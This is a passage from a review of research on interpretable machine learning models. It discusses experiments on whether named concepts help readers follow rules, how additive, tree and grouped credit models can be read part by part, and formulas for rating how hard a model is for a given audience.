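The rules contained one, three or five concepts, each a combination of conditions that came up more than once. In the named version, an extra line defined each concept and the four main rules used its name. In the unnamed version, the four rules spelled out the combination every time. Readers needed every concept to reach the answer. Each person answered 18 questions, covering both versions and all three numbers of concepts.

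Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people online for each subject but kept only those who passed the practice questions, which left 62 for recipes and 55 for medicines. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules fairly well.

People who answered correctly took about 8 seconds longer with named concepts in the recipe version and about 13 seconds longer in the medicine version, although the researchers had expected names to save time. (The recipe and medicine labels follow the table of results, but the text seems to swap them.) Each additional concept added about 6 seconds, averaged over the named and unnamed versions. This figure therefore measures the extra time needed to work through another combination of conditions, whether or not it has a name.

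Accuracy did not change reliably with the number of concepts or with naming. The odds of a correct answer were 16% to 22% lower without names, but this could be chance. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so any difficulty would mostly show up as extra time. People rated the unnamed rules slightly easier to use. But as Lage and colleagues point out, online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may have preferred the faster version.

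### Did the names cost time, or the extra lines?

The named version was also longer, by one, three or five lines (three on average). In a separate experiment on length, Lage and colleagues found that each extra line added about one second, so the added length would explain only about 3 of the 8 or 13 seconds.

The same calculation gives a different answer for an earlier study by largely the same team. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) used similar alien rules but asked people only to check recommendations. The rules had one to five concepts, so the named version again had three extra lines on average. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in either paper.

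| Seconds | Recipes, Narayanan and colleagues | Medicines, Narayanan and colleagues | Recipes, Lage and colleagues | Medicines, Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time with named concepts | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| Cost of one extra line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Cost of three extra lines | 11.3 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Time left to explain | 4.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 9.5 |

In Narayanan and colleagues' data, the extra lines account for most of the delay from adding names, and the remainder is small enough to be chance. The researchers themselves thought the delay was more than the extra lines alone could explain. In the later study, the extra lines account for less than half of the delay.

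Even there, the calculation may make the names look worse than they were. In the length experiments, readers could skip lines that did not apply to the alien. In the concept experiments, they needed every definition and had to find each one, then return to the rule that used it. A definition line therefore probably takes longer to use than an ordinary line. Lage and colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant conditions might reduce this extra time.

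The names also saved little writing. Suppose a concept combines *k* conditions and the rules use it *u* times. Without a name, the rules contain *k* × *u* conditions. With a name, they contain the *k* conditions of the definition, the name beside it, and the name again at each of the *u* uses, which makes *k* + *u* + 1 items. The named version is therefore shorter only if

(*k* − 1)(*u* − 1) > 2

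Each concept in the study by Lage and colleagues appeared twice in the rules. For a concept that combined two conditions, spelling it out took four items and naming it took five. In the hospital score, each finding appears only once, so *u* = 1 and a name can never make the sheet shorter. A name could help only by making the findings easier to think about together.

The names in the earlier study were unlikely to help readers. One of them, "windy", meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. Readers had to learn an arbitrary combination and also ignore the word's ordinary meaning. A patient may not know what "failing circulation" on the hospital score involves, but the name gives him at least a rough idea.

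### Family relations without the word "parent"

People already have a concept for some combinations of terms, such as "parent", which combines "father" and "mother". *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, by Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, uses "parent" to test whether such a concept makes a set of rules easier to follow.

Schmid and colleagues used rules that defined family relations. Without the concept of a parent, defining a great-grandparent takes eight rules, one for each way of combining fathers and mothers over three generations. With the concept, it takes one rule with three conditions (X is a parent of U, U is a parent of Z, and Z is a parent of Y) and two short rules saying that fathers and mothers are parents. In general, a chain of *n* parents takes 2ⁿ rules without the concept and three rules with it. The table shows the number of rules and conditions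 in each of their four definitions.

| Relation | Without the concept | With the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 rules, 4 conditions | 3 rules, 4 conditions |
| Grandparent | 4 rules, 8 conditions | 3 rules, 4 conditions |
| Great-grandparent | 8 rules, 24 conditions | 3 rules, 5 conditions |
| Ancestor | 4 rules, 6 conditions | 4 rules, 5 conditions |

The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog, the programming language of the rules. They answered seven questions about each relation. Some students saw a family tree and the words "father" and "mother", while others saw the same structure with codes in place of all the names. Each student had the extra concept in two of the four problems. Schmid and colleagues always labelled it "p1", never "parent", so they were testing a familiar concept with a meaningless label.

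The extra concept did not help in general. The clearest sign of a benefit was for great-grandparents, where the concept removed the most text. This benefit appeared only among students who saw codes instead of family words and answered the questions before trying to name the relation. They scored about 1.6 points higher out of seven with the concept than without it, but they were one subgroup among many, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.09).

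The words "father" and "mother" gave more consistent results. For all four relations, students scored higher on average with these words than with codes, but the difference was significant only for grandfathers and close to significant for great-grandparents. The students given these words also saw an ordinary family tree, so the whole problem was more familiar to them, not just the names in the rules.

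The grandfather result may also be unreliable. In the published rules, the version with p1 makes X a parent of Z and Z the father of Y. This includes a father's mother and leaves out a mother's father, so it doesn't define a grandfather. If the students saw the rules in this form, the two versions had different correct answers. That might help explain why only 28 of the 78 students named this relation correctly, compared with 50 for the grandparent relation.

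Students who could name a relation did better on the questions about it. For ancestors, students who gave the right name averaged 5.8 points, compared with 3.1 for those who gave a wrong one. Some wrong names were too narrow, such as "grandfather" for grandparent, and others were too broad, such as "related" for ancestor.

However, this doesn't show that thinking of the name helped them. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, report the same experiment and acknowledge that students may instead have recognised a relation because they could already answer questions about it. Schmid and colleagues also found that students asked to name the relation before answering did not generally score higher than those asked to name it afterwards, which fits this explanation.

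More experienced readers may supply missing names themselves. Schmid and colleagues first tried their questions on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London who knew Prolog well. About a third of them made notes on their papers, and some of the notes showed that they had named the relations before answering, without being told to. Schmid and colleagues say this group gained nothing from familiar names or the extra concept, but 13 of the 16 got every question right, so there was hardly any room for improvement.

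Muggleton and colleagues ran a second experiment, which disguised the grandparent relation as a fictional chemistry problem. They asked 22 students to work out the rules from examples, and only one succeeded. The others averaged 1.8 points out of seven on the questions. After reading the rules that a machine learning program had found, they averaged 5.2. Another 21 students, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.3. So people can apply rules full of unfamiliar names, at least when there are only four rules. But Muggleton and colleagues compared having rules with having none, and did not test whether better names would raise scores further.

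### A concept taught on the spot

A concept can also be new to readers but easy to learn. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands. Players take turns claiming one of nine territories, and win by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. All participants first learned what a "pair" was, which means holding two of the three territories needed to win while the third is still free.

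The concept of a pair makes it easier to plan ahead. Without it, a player who wants to win in two moves has to consider every reply the opponent could make and check that a winning move remains after each. With it, the player looks for a move that leaves the opponent with no pairs and creates two of his own, because the opponent can block only one.

Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the results of the 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. All 58 practised on example positions and saw the correct moves. Half also received explanations, in words and pictures, based on rules a program had learned.

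| Positions to win in | Rule in the explanation | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Complete an island or a set of resources | No clear effect |
| Two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better scores (*p* = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, then win in two moves | Worse scores (*p* = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than working out the answer directly. For a win in one move, the explanation saved players no effort. For a win in three moves, the rule was too long, amounting to seven rules when written out in full.

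The three-move result matters for model size because the longer rule used the same concept as the shorter one, a pair. The longer rule still harmed people's play, even though they knew what a pair was. In describing their strategies for these positions, online workers rarely mentioned more than one of the rule's four conditions about pairs, and students rarely mentioned more than two. Ai and colleagues take this to mean that the online workers could learn roughly two rules and the students roughly four. But only 13 students took part, so the difference between the groups is very uncertain.

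The experiment can't show how much the word "pair" contributed, because both groups learned it and every explanation used it. But it suggests that people can use a concept they learned only minutes earlier, if the rule is short. The concept also had advantages over the alien concepts. It had a sensible name, it stayed the same from one question to the next, and the screen highlighted a player's pairs in bold.

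In earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, Ai and colleagues found no consistent effect. They think the adults knew the game too well to improve much, while the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren. If so, explanations may help only a narrow range of readers, those who know enough to follow them but still need them.

### Is a name useful only to readers who know the concept?

These results might arise because a name helps readers who already have the concept but takes extra effort for those who don't. This fits a distinction made by Muggleton and colleagues, who call a name public for a group if everyone in it already has the concept, and private otherwise. "Skewer" is public for chess players and private for most other people. If this explanation is right, the same name could make a model effectively smaller for an expert and larger for a novice.

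The alien experiments support the second half of the hypothesis, since the concepts were new to everybody and people were slower with names. But the island game suggests that a new concept can still be worth learning. The evidence for the first half is indirect. Students did better with "father" and "mother" than with codes, but those words named single terms, not groups.

The table shows how far each experiment tested the hypothesis.

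| Experiment | Did readers already have the concept? | Did the name suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alien rules | No | No, in the published example |
| Family relations | Yes | No, the label was "p1" |
| Island game | They had just learned it | Yes |

A specialist who reads "failing circulation" on the hospital score differs from all of these readers because she has long known the concept and the name fits it. None of the three experiments compared a model that uses a name like this with the same model without it. Lage and colleagues say they don't know whether the familiarity of a concept matters, and Schmid and colleagues left the study of concepts new to the reader for later work.

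The family rules could provide a fairer test. One group of students would see the eight rules for a great-grandparent, a second would see the three rules with "p1", and a third would see the same three rules with "parent". Researchers could repeat the test with "father or sister" in place of "father or mother", which would keep the rules the same length. This combination has no ordinary name, so the third version would call it "dorp". If the hypothesis is right, "parent" should help more than "p1", but "dorp" should help no more than "p1".

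Such a test should record mistakes as well as speed. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the experiments by Muggleton and colleagues partly measure how well a model fits what readers already know, not only whether they can apply it. A familiar name could improve that fit and still lead to mistakes. Suppose the hospital score defines failing circulation as any two of its three findings. A specialist might consider very low blood pressure alone enough, skip the definition because she thinks she knows it, and misapply the score. A patient with no definition of his own would have to read the one on the sheet. Designers who borrow a term from experts should therefore check that the model uses it as experts do, and point out any difference.

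### Can practice turn a new concept into a chunk?

The delay in the alien experiments came from meeting each concept for the first time. Every question was about another alien with its own rules, so people had no chance to get used to a definition. Practice might have helped, as it did for Smith when he drilled himself on new names for groups of binary digits.

Some computer models of learning make the same prediction. *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* describes one called PARSER, in which each chunk has a strength that rises whenever the learner meets it and falls through forgetting. By this account, "failing circulation" would become a stronger chunk for a patient each time he used the score and would fade if he stopped. The specialist would already have a strong chunk from her work, if the score used the term in the same way.

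Designers could also teach concepts in stages. Ai and colleagues suggest starting with short rules that are easy to apply, then building longer ones from them once people have learned them. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) follows up this idea, using definitions learned earlier as background knowledge for later ones. For the hospital score, a new nurse might first learn to recognise failing circulation, lungs and kidneys separately, and then learn how the score combines them.

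But people can learn to use a concept quickly without storing it as one chunk. In the alien and family experiments, people could see the rules while they answered, so they did not have to hold the definitions in memory. Researchers could test whether a name had become a chunk by letting people use one model for several weeks, then hiding it and asking them to write down its rules. If people recalled each definition as a group, and remembered more of the model than people who had practised without names, the names would probably be working as chunks.

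Whether naming groups of terms is worthwhile depends on how often someone will use the model. If a new concept takes a minute to learn and then saves two seconds per use, the reader recovers that minute after 30 uses. A nurse who scores ten patients a night would reach that point on her third shift, but a loan applicant who reads one decision would lose time. For him, it may be better to spell out the few terms that affected his application without introducing new concepts.

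## Which large models can be read one part at a time?

A group name saves effort only if the reader can use it without going back to what it stands for. A model is modular if this is true throughout, so that a reader can understand each part without holding the others in mind. A part can be understood this way if it affects the rest of the model only through a small output that the reader understands.

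The kidney lines of the hospital score meet the condition. Their three findings can occur in eight combinations, but they pass only a subtotal between 0 and 4 to the rest of the score. If a patient already has 3 points from the circulation and the lungs, the specialist knows that 2 more from the kidneys will trigger a call to the doctor, whichever findings supplied the 3. If high creatinine scored 2 points only in patients with low blood pressure, she would have to check the circulation lines before she could read the kidney lines. A unit inside a neural network can fail the condition even though it passes on only a single number, because that number may not stand for anything a reader could name.

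The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, the co-author of the 1973 chess study. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak. One of his examples was a building with good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take days to do so. Someone who studies one room for a few hours can therefore ignore the others, and over a longer period she needs only the average temperature of each room. Cowan defined a chunk in much the same way, so a group of terms linked like this may also be easier to learn as one chunk.

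### How many terms could layers hold?

If a reader can handle four units at once, a plain list can have four terms. Four groups of four terms hold 16 terms, and four larger groups, each containing four of those groups, hold 64. To see the whole model, the reader would look at 21 displays of four items each: one for the larger groups, four for the smaller groups and 16 for the terms. The model would also need 20 group names, which take time to learn if the concepts are new.

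The total depends heavily on the number the designer starts with.

| Units a reader can handle at once | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 7 | 7 | 49 | 343 |

Sweller and colleagues estimated that people can compare or combine two or three items at a time. With two or three items in each part, three layers might hold only 8 to 27 terms for an auditor. An expert who sees each group of three familiar terms as one unit could handle three times as many, because the terms within each group would form a further layer that she doesn't need to read.

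This arithmetic assumes that the groups don't interfere with one another. A model with 24 terms has 24 × 23 ÷ 2 = 276 possible pairs of terms. If the designer sorts the terms into six groups of four, each group contains six pairs, so 36 pairs lie within groups and 240 lie across them. A fitting program that can link any two terms will therefore have far more chances to link terms across groups than within one. If three such links joined the six groups in pairs, a reader could no longer read any group alone.

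If the groups affect one another only through their outputs, the reader has 15 pairs of groups to consider instead of 240 pairs of terms. This gain comes from restricting what the model can do, so putting the terms of an unrestricted model under headings would not produce it. Six groups are also more than four units, so even this model would need another layer at the top.

### Curves that add up

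Additive models apply the restriction to every feature. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, gives their standard form, which in simple notation is

*s* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where *b* is a starting value, each *x* is a feature, and each *f* is a curve that shows how many points the model gives for each value of that feature. Scoring systems are a special case. The hospital score has one step where an additive model might have a curve, so potassium adds either nothing or 1 point, while a curve could rise gradually.

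Each part adds to the total independently of the others. If a patient's potassium rises from 4 to 6, the total changes by *f*(6) − *f*(4), whatever the other findings are. A model of a yes-or-no outcome then turns the total *s* into a probability, usually with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), and the change in probability does depend on the other findings. One extra point raises the risk from 5% to 12% if the total was −3, from 50% to 73% if it was 0, and from 95% to 98% if it was 3. So a doctor can read from one curve how many points potassium adds, but she also needs the patient's current total to work out how many percentage points of risk it adds.

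Some additive models also include interactions between two features, each plotted as a surface instead of a curve. A reader can still look at one surface at a time. But the effect of a feature such as blood pressure is then split between its own curve and every surface that includes it, so she has to look at several plots to see the whole effect.

There is some evidence that people can read these models. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which introduces a neural network in additive form, cites a 2020 clinical user study by Hegselmann and colleagues, which found that doctors could interpret additive models. Those models included interactions, so they weren't the easiest kind to read. *NODE-GAM* also cites a study by Tan and colleagues in which additive models helped people discover more patterns than a decision tree did, and one by Kaur and colleagues in which people answered questions more accurately,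 and with less mental effort, with an additive model than with SHAP. These results support the additive format but don't establish how many curves a person can take in before forgetting the rest of the model.

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) built an additive model of the risk that a patient will need to return to intensive care within three days. They were concerned that dangerous properties can go unnoticed in models that nobody can read, so they had clinicians inspect the model after training. Such an inspection is practical with an additive model because clinicians can divide the work, each checking a few curves against what she knows. But this procedure could miss a problem that arises only from two curves in combination.

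### One path through a large tree

A large tree is modular for a different reason: each case follows only one path. A tree of yes-or-no questions with 1,024 equally deep end points contains 1,023 questions, but classifying a case takes only ten of them. This fits Piltaver and colleagues' finding that the depth of the answer mattered more than the size of the tree when people classified a case.

The lower branches of a tree don't make sense by themselves, though. A question about potassium might apply only to patients with low blood pressure and normal lactate, and a reader who forgot those conditions would misunderstand it. Potassium might also appear on 20 branches, with a different threshold on each. To find out how the model treats potassium in general, a doctor would have to search the whole tree, while in an additive model she would look at one curve.

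The additive model is the less convenient of the two for a single patient. If it has 40 curves, the doctor must add up all 40 contributions or trust the computer to do it. Whether a large model can be read in parts therefore depends on whether the reader is asking about one case or one feature. Neither kind of model is much help to someone who has to ask about all the cases and features.

### A credit model in two layers

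In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), a credit-scoring company, challenged researchers to build an explainable model of the risk that a borrower would not repay. The data covered about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their homes. Each application had 23 features from credit records, and the model had to predict whether the borrower would be at least 90 days late with a payment in the next 24 months.

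Chen, Lin and colleagues entered a two-layer model, which they describe in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) and more fully in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

1. Chen and colleagues sorted the 23 features into ten groups, called subscales, using the descriptions that came with the data. Each subscale has between one and four features. One of them covers the length of a borrower's credit history, with the age of the oldest account, the age of the newest and the average age.
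2. Each feature has a curve made of flat steps. One feature is a risk estimate from an outside source, on which higher values are safer. A value below 64 adds 1.799 points, a value from 71 to 75 adds 0.269, and a value of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. Where risk ought to move in only one direction, the training method forces the curve to do the same.
3. Each subscale adds up its points and turns the total into a probability of default, as though the lender knew nothing else about the borrower.
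4. The model multiplies each of the ten probabilities by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a final probability.

A reader can understand each subscale on its own because its output is a single number between 0 and 1 that means something to a lender. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary two-layer neural network has essentially the same form. But that network connects every feature to every unit in its first layer, so its units have no such meaning.

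The third step also keeps most of the complications inside the subscales. In a subscale with a weight of 2, one extra point from a feature raises the subscale's contribution by 0.46 if its total was 0, but by only 0.06 if its total was already 3. The effect of a feature therefore depends on the other features in its own subscale, but not on those in the other nine until the model converts the final sum. The 23 features form 253 possible pairs. Given the sizes of the subscales, at most 25 of these pairs can be in the same subscale, so a reader studying a subscale can ignore at least 228.

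Grouping the features into subscales did not make the predictions worse. Over ten rounds of testing, the model's average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 73.6% for a model with the same kind of curves but no subscales. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, was 0.806 with subscales and 0.805 without. These differences are far smaller than the variation between rounds, which had a standard deviation of about two percentage points for accuracy. A two-layer neural network using the same stepped features was 73.1% accurate.

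The result may not carry over to other fields. Chen and colleagues (2018) remark that most methods perform about equally well on data like these, where each feature is meaningful on its own. If an illness depended on a combination of a kidney finding and a lung finding, a model that kept the two organs apart could not learn that relationship, and grouping would make the model less accurate.

Chen and colleagues also built an online display that lets the user click on a subscale to see its calculation. Colours show how much each subscale adds to the risk, so a lender can open the most important ones first. The same ranking supplies reasons for refusing a loan. Experts at FICO tried the system and gave it an award, which suggests that it appealed to professionals, but Chen and colleagues report no test of whether lenders or applicants understood the model. The model's top layer also has ten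 subscales, which is more than either four or seven units.

### Reading a model in stages

A designer can also decide in what order a reader meets the terms. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, describe reading a model as a path of small steps, such as adding or changing one weight at a time. They rate a path by how wrong the model is after each step:

*L* = *γc*₁ + *γ*²*c*₂ + … + *γ*ⁿ*c*ₙ

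where *c* is the error after a step, *n* is the number of steps and *γ* sets how much the later steps matter. A lower *L* means a model that is easier to read. When *γ* is very large, the number of steps outweighs everything else, and the measure turns into a plain count of terms. When *γ* is small, the measure favours paths that are accurate from the start, even if they are long. A term budget is therefore one extreme of this measure, suitable for a reader who only cares about the finished model.

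Their example predicts a child's age from height and weight, both on a standard scale. The best model, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 2.04 for a model with no terms. The table compares three ways to build a model in two steps. The last two columns are calculated from the published errors.

| Path | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | *L* when *γ* = 1 | *L* when *γ* = 10 |
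|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, then weight | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Weight, then height | 4.74 | 0.25 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Best possible step each time | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

The first two paths end at the same model, but if a reader starts with weight, the model after the first step is worse than having no model. The third path gives the height term the value that works best without weight, then makes the best single change available. Its first step is better, but it ends at a worse model. It is the best path when *γ* is 1, but worse than the first path when *γ* is 10. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the choice between the first and third paths depends on the user. A patient who will stop after one line might be better off with the third path, and an auditor who will read to the end might be better off with the first.

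Another example applies the method to test scores in Californian schools. The starting model has a single term, the share of pupils who get a subsidised lunch, with a weight of −0.87 and an error of 0.122. The first step adds the average income of the district, which doesn't reduce the error. The second changes the weight for lunches to −0.59. Two more steps add the share of pupils who are learning English and the spending per pupil, and bring the error down to 0.097, close to the best possible 0.095. The path is short, but the reader has to revise the weight she has just learned for lunches, because lunches and income partly measure the same poverty.

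Bertsimas and colleagues did not test their measure on readers. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, did test a related idea. They trained an AI system to predict the prices of houses near Seattle and explained it with four features: bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age. Each had a multiplier, and the explanation added a fixed amount at the end. Bo and colleagues compared four formats:

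- **One set:** the same multipliers for every house.
- **Two sets:** one for houses under 2,500 square feet and an unrelated one for larger houses.
- **Base and changes:** one set for the smaller houses, with additions for the larger ones. For instance, 1,000 square feet of living area adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one. The method leaves as many multipliers unchanged as it can.
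- **A set per house:** new multipliers for each house, fitted to similar houses.

The single set's predictions differed from the AI system's by $68,400 on average, the most of the four. The average difference was $53,800 for the base with changes, $48,500 for the two separate sets and $32,400 for the individual sets. So linking the two sets made the explanation slightly less faithful than keeping them apart.

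In the main experiment, 160 people recruited online each saw 30 houses in one of the formats. For each house, they estimated the price the AI system would give, then saw the explanation and estimated again. Before seeing the explanation, people who had learned from a single set were off by $270,100 on average, the largest error of any format, compared with $172,600 for the other three together. A short explanation can leave people with a worse understanding than a longer one. People took about 47 seconds per house with a single set or with a base and changes, and about 56 seconds with the other two formats.

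The evidence on memory is weaker. When Bo and colleagues later asked people to recall the numbers, they found no significant difference between the formats for most of the multipliers. The exception was the fixed amount, which people recalled better from a base with changes than from a single set or from individual sets. But they didn't recall it significantly better than from two separate sets, which is the fairest comparison because the two formats contain similar information. People also didn't find the task easier with any one format.

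The experiment provides little evidence about large models, since even two full sets contain only ten numbers. It also excluded 336 people who failed the screening questions, about two-thirds of those who took them. The remaining participants could already use a table of multipliers, so the results may not apply to readers with little model literacy. Bo and colleagues drew each person's houses at random from both sizes, so they tested the format more than the effect of learning the simple case first.

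In *Explaining AI Without Code*, a pilot study, ten novices and ten experts in machine learning used DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. They were offered three kinds of explanation: how a prediction changes with one feature, how much the model relies on each feature, and how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Half of each group generated and studied the explanations one after another, and the other half studied all three together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two approaches (*p* = 0.38).

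The study had only five novices and five experts on each schedule, so it could have missed even a large difference. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to understanding. The study can't show whether novices need stages more than domain experts do, because its experts were chosen for their knowledge of models, and it presented different explanations in stages rather than the terms of one model.

### Does size stop mattering?

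Sokol and Vogt make the strongest claim for trees and additive models, which is that these models can, with caveats, stay interpretable at any size. One caveat is that a small piece of a model, even a truthful one, gives only a partial view.

For someone who looks up one patient's path or one feature's curve, the claim seems right, and a limit on the total number of terms would only remove information. An auditor also needs to know how the parts work together. If an additive model had eight curves for signs of failing circulation, a doctor who checked them one by one could approve them all without noticing that together they count the same illness eight times.

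People may also leave out some parts when they add them up. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI model's decisions from five attributes. Some of the explanations they saw used bars to show how strongly each attribute pushed the decision one way or the other. The students often considered only the largest bars, and turned to the smaller ones when the decision looked close. That works well with five attributes. But with 24 attributes, four bars of +1 and 20 of −0.25 would add up to −1, and someone who looked only at the four large bars would confidently predict the wrong decision.

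Rawshan and colleagues then built simulated readers, based on real people's strategies, and gave them between one and nine attributes. With these bars, the simulated readers predicted more accurately when they had more attributes. However, the program makes them add up every bar, so it can't show at what point real people would start to leave some out.

Even in a purely additive model, correlated features make it hard to interpret one term at a time. In the model of children's ages, height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, and heavier children tend to be older. From the published figures, a child whose weight is one unit above average is about 2.12 × 0.9 − 0.94 = 0.97 units older than average. But the weight term is −0.94, because among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger. Someone who read that term without considering height might conclude that heavier children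 tend to be younger overall.

The data also don't determine the two coefficients precisely. If the designer changed the model to 1.62 × height − 0.44 × weight, the error would rise only from 0.25 to 0.30, even though the coefficient on weight would be less than half as large. When two features usually move together, a model can shift points from one to the other with little effect on its predictions. A doctor who finds one of the curves too steep may therefore be seeing an arbitrary division of points between two curves rather than a mistake.

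For the same reason, deleting a suspicious term can make a model less accurate. Removing weight from the age model and leaving the height term at 2.12 raises the error to 1.13. If the designer refits the model, the height term falls to about 1.27 and the error is only 0.42. Clinicians who reject some of an additive model's curves should therefore ask for a refit and then recheck the curves they had already approved.

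Designers can limit the problem by putting correlated features in the same group, in line with Simon's rule. The reader then considers height and weight together, and their joint output is easier to judge than either term alone. The credit model partly does this, since its subscales contain related features. But one subscale contains only the outside risk estimate, which itself combines many signs of risk. A borrower who has missed payments may well score badly on both that subscale and the one for late payments, so a lender still has to compare the two before she can tell what either one adds.

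Knowledge of the subject helps here even if it doesn't expand the reader's working memory. An intensive-care specialist knows that creatinine tends to rise when the kidneys produce less urine, so she would read the two curves together even if they were on different pages. A patient would probably see them as two separate facts about his kidneys, unless the designer printed them side by side with a note that they usually change together.

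## How could a limit be set for a particular audience?

A designer who wants separate limits for specialists and patients has to express what each group knows as a number. Some researchers calculate how hard a model is to understand from a list of things its readers already understand. Others fit a formula to the answers people give about models of different sizes.

### Calculating difficulty from what readers know

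Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, score each pairing of an algorithm and an audience. A higher score means the algorithm is harder for that audience to understand. The calculation has four steps.

1. Break the algorithm down into basic operations, such as adding and multiplying.
2. Look for groups of operations that the audience already knows as one operation, and merge them. Someone who knows how to take an average doesn't need to see it as an addition followed by a division.
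3. For each operation that remains, count the conditions the reader has to keep in mind and the parent operations, whose results feed directly into it. Add 1 for the operation itself.
4. Raise *e* (about 2.718) to the power of that count, and add up the results for all the operations.

An operation with *c* conditions and *p* parents therefore adds e^(*c* + *p* + 1) to the score.

Their first example calculates revenue from a list of items. A reader with low algorithmic literacy (a kind of model literacy) multiplies each price by the quantity sold, then adds up the results. The multiplication has no parents and scores e, while the addition has one parent and scores e². A reader with high algorithmic literacy knows the dot product, a single operation that multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, so the whole task scores e. The second task counts only items that cost more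 than $10, and the third counts only those that also sold more than 100 units. Each new condition applies to every operation, so it multiplies the score by e for both groups.

| Task | Low algorithmic literacy | High algorithmic literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all items | e + e² = 10.1 | e = 2.7 |
| Only items over $10 | e² + e³ = 27.5 | e² = 7.4 |
| Only items over $10 with more than 100 sold | e³ + e⁴ = 74.7 | e³ = 20.1 |

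If a company set a limit of 25, it could show only the first task to the low-literacy group but all three to the high-literacy group. The limit is the same for everyone, and the difference between the audiences comes from how they divide up the work.

However, the score does not depend on how long a list is. Lalor and Guo assume that everybody is familiar with the idea of doing something to all the items, so the first task scores 10.1 whether there are five products or five thousand. The hospital score would likewise be rated no harder to add up with 90 lines than with nine, because the user repeats the same step for each line, multiplying the finding (1 if present, 0 if absent) by its points and adding the result to the total. That may be reasonable for a nurse who only has to learn the procedure, but it does not protect an auditor from a model with too many terms.

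The score also leaves out knowledge of the subject. Lalor and Guo say that other kinds of expertise matter, but in their worked examples the two groups differ only in mathematics. They decided what each group knows from the contents of two American exams, one equivalent to finishing high school and the other for admission to graduate study in mathematics. An intensive-care specialist who never studied vectors would fall into the same low group as most patients, despite her medical knowledge.

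Nobody has measured whether difficulty grows by a factor of e with each extra condition or parent. Lalor and Guo chose an exponential because they expect difficulty to rise faster than the number of things a reader must combine, and they accept that another function might work. The choice affects which tasks count as harder. With a factor of e, the first revenue task is easier for the low-literacy group (10.1) than the third task is for the high-literacy group (20.1). With a factor of 1.5, the scores would be 3.8 and 3.4, and the order would reverse.

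In a second example, Lalor and Guo score two programs that predict how someone will rate a film. The simpler one starts from the average of all ratings and adjusts it for the film and the person. It scores 172 for both groups. The other averages the ratings of people with similar tastes, and scores 360 for the low-literacy group and 259 for the high-literacy group. It predicts better, with a typical error of 0.79 compared with 0.87, but Lalor and Guo suggest that managers might still prefer the simpler program because it is much easier to understand. They report no study in which people tried to understand either program, and they consider this an advantage of the method, because a computer can produce the scores without the expense of recruiting readers.

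### Can knowing more make the score worse?

Lalor and Guo also claim that an audience's score can never rise when the audience learns something new. Their proof is that merging operations leaves fewer operations to add up. But a merged operation can have more parents than any of the operations it replaces, and the formula penalises parents heavily, so the score might rise.

Suppose a program calculates a patient's anion gap, a standard check on blood chemistry, from the average readings of four substances. It adds the averages for sodium and potassium, adds the averages for chloride and bicarbonate, and subtracts the second total from the first. Each of the three operations has two parents, so they score 3 × e³ = 60.3 in total. A specialist knows the anion gap as a single operation with four parents, which scores e⁵ = 148.4. According to the formula, she would find the calculation more than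 twice as hard as a patient would.

This example shows a fault in the formula, but the claim behind the formula could still be true of people. Researchers could test that claim by teaching the dot product to a random half of a class, then timing everyone on the three revenue tasks. One reason to run the test is the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices can hinder experts.

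### Learning a formula from readers' answers

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, started from people's answers. They recruited 334 people through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and gave each of them eight multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas. Half the questions concerned the output of a formula. The other half concerned its behaviour when one variable changed, such as whether the output could grow without limit. The researchers combined the share of correct answers with people's confidence in them, and fitted this equation:

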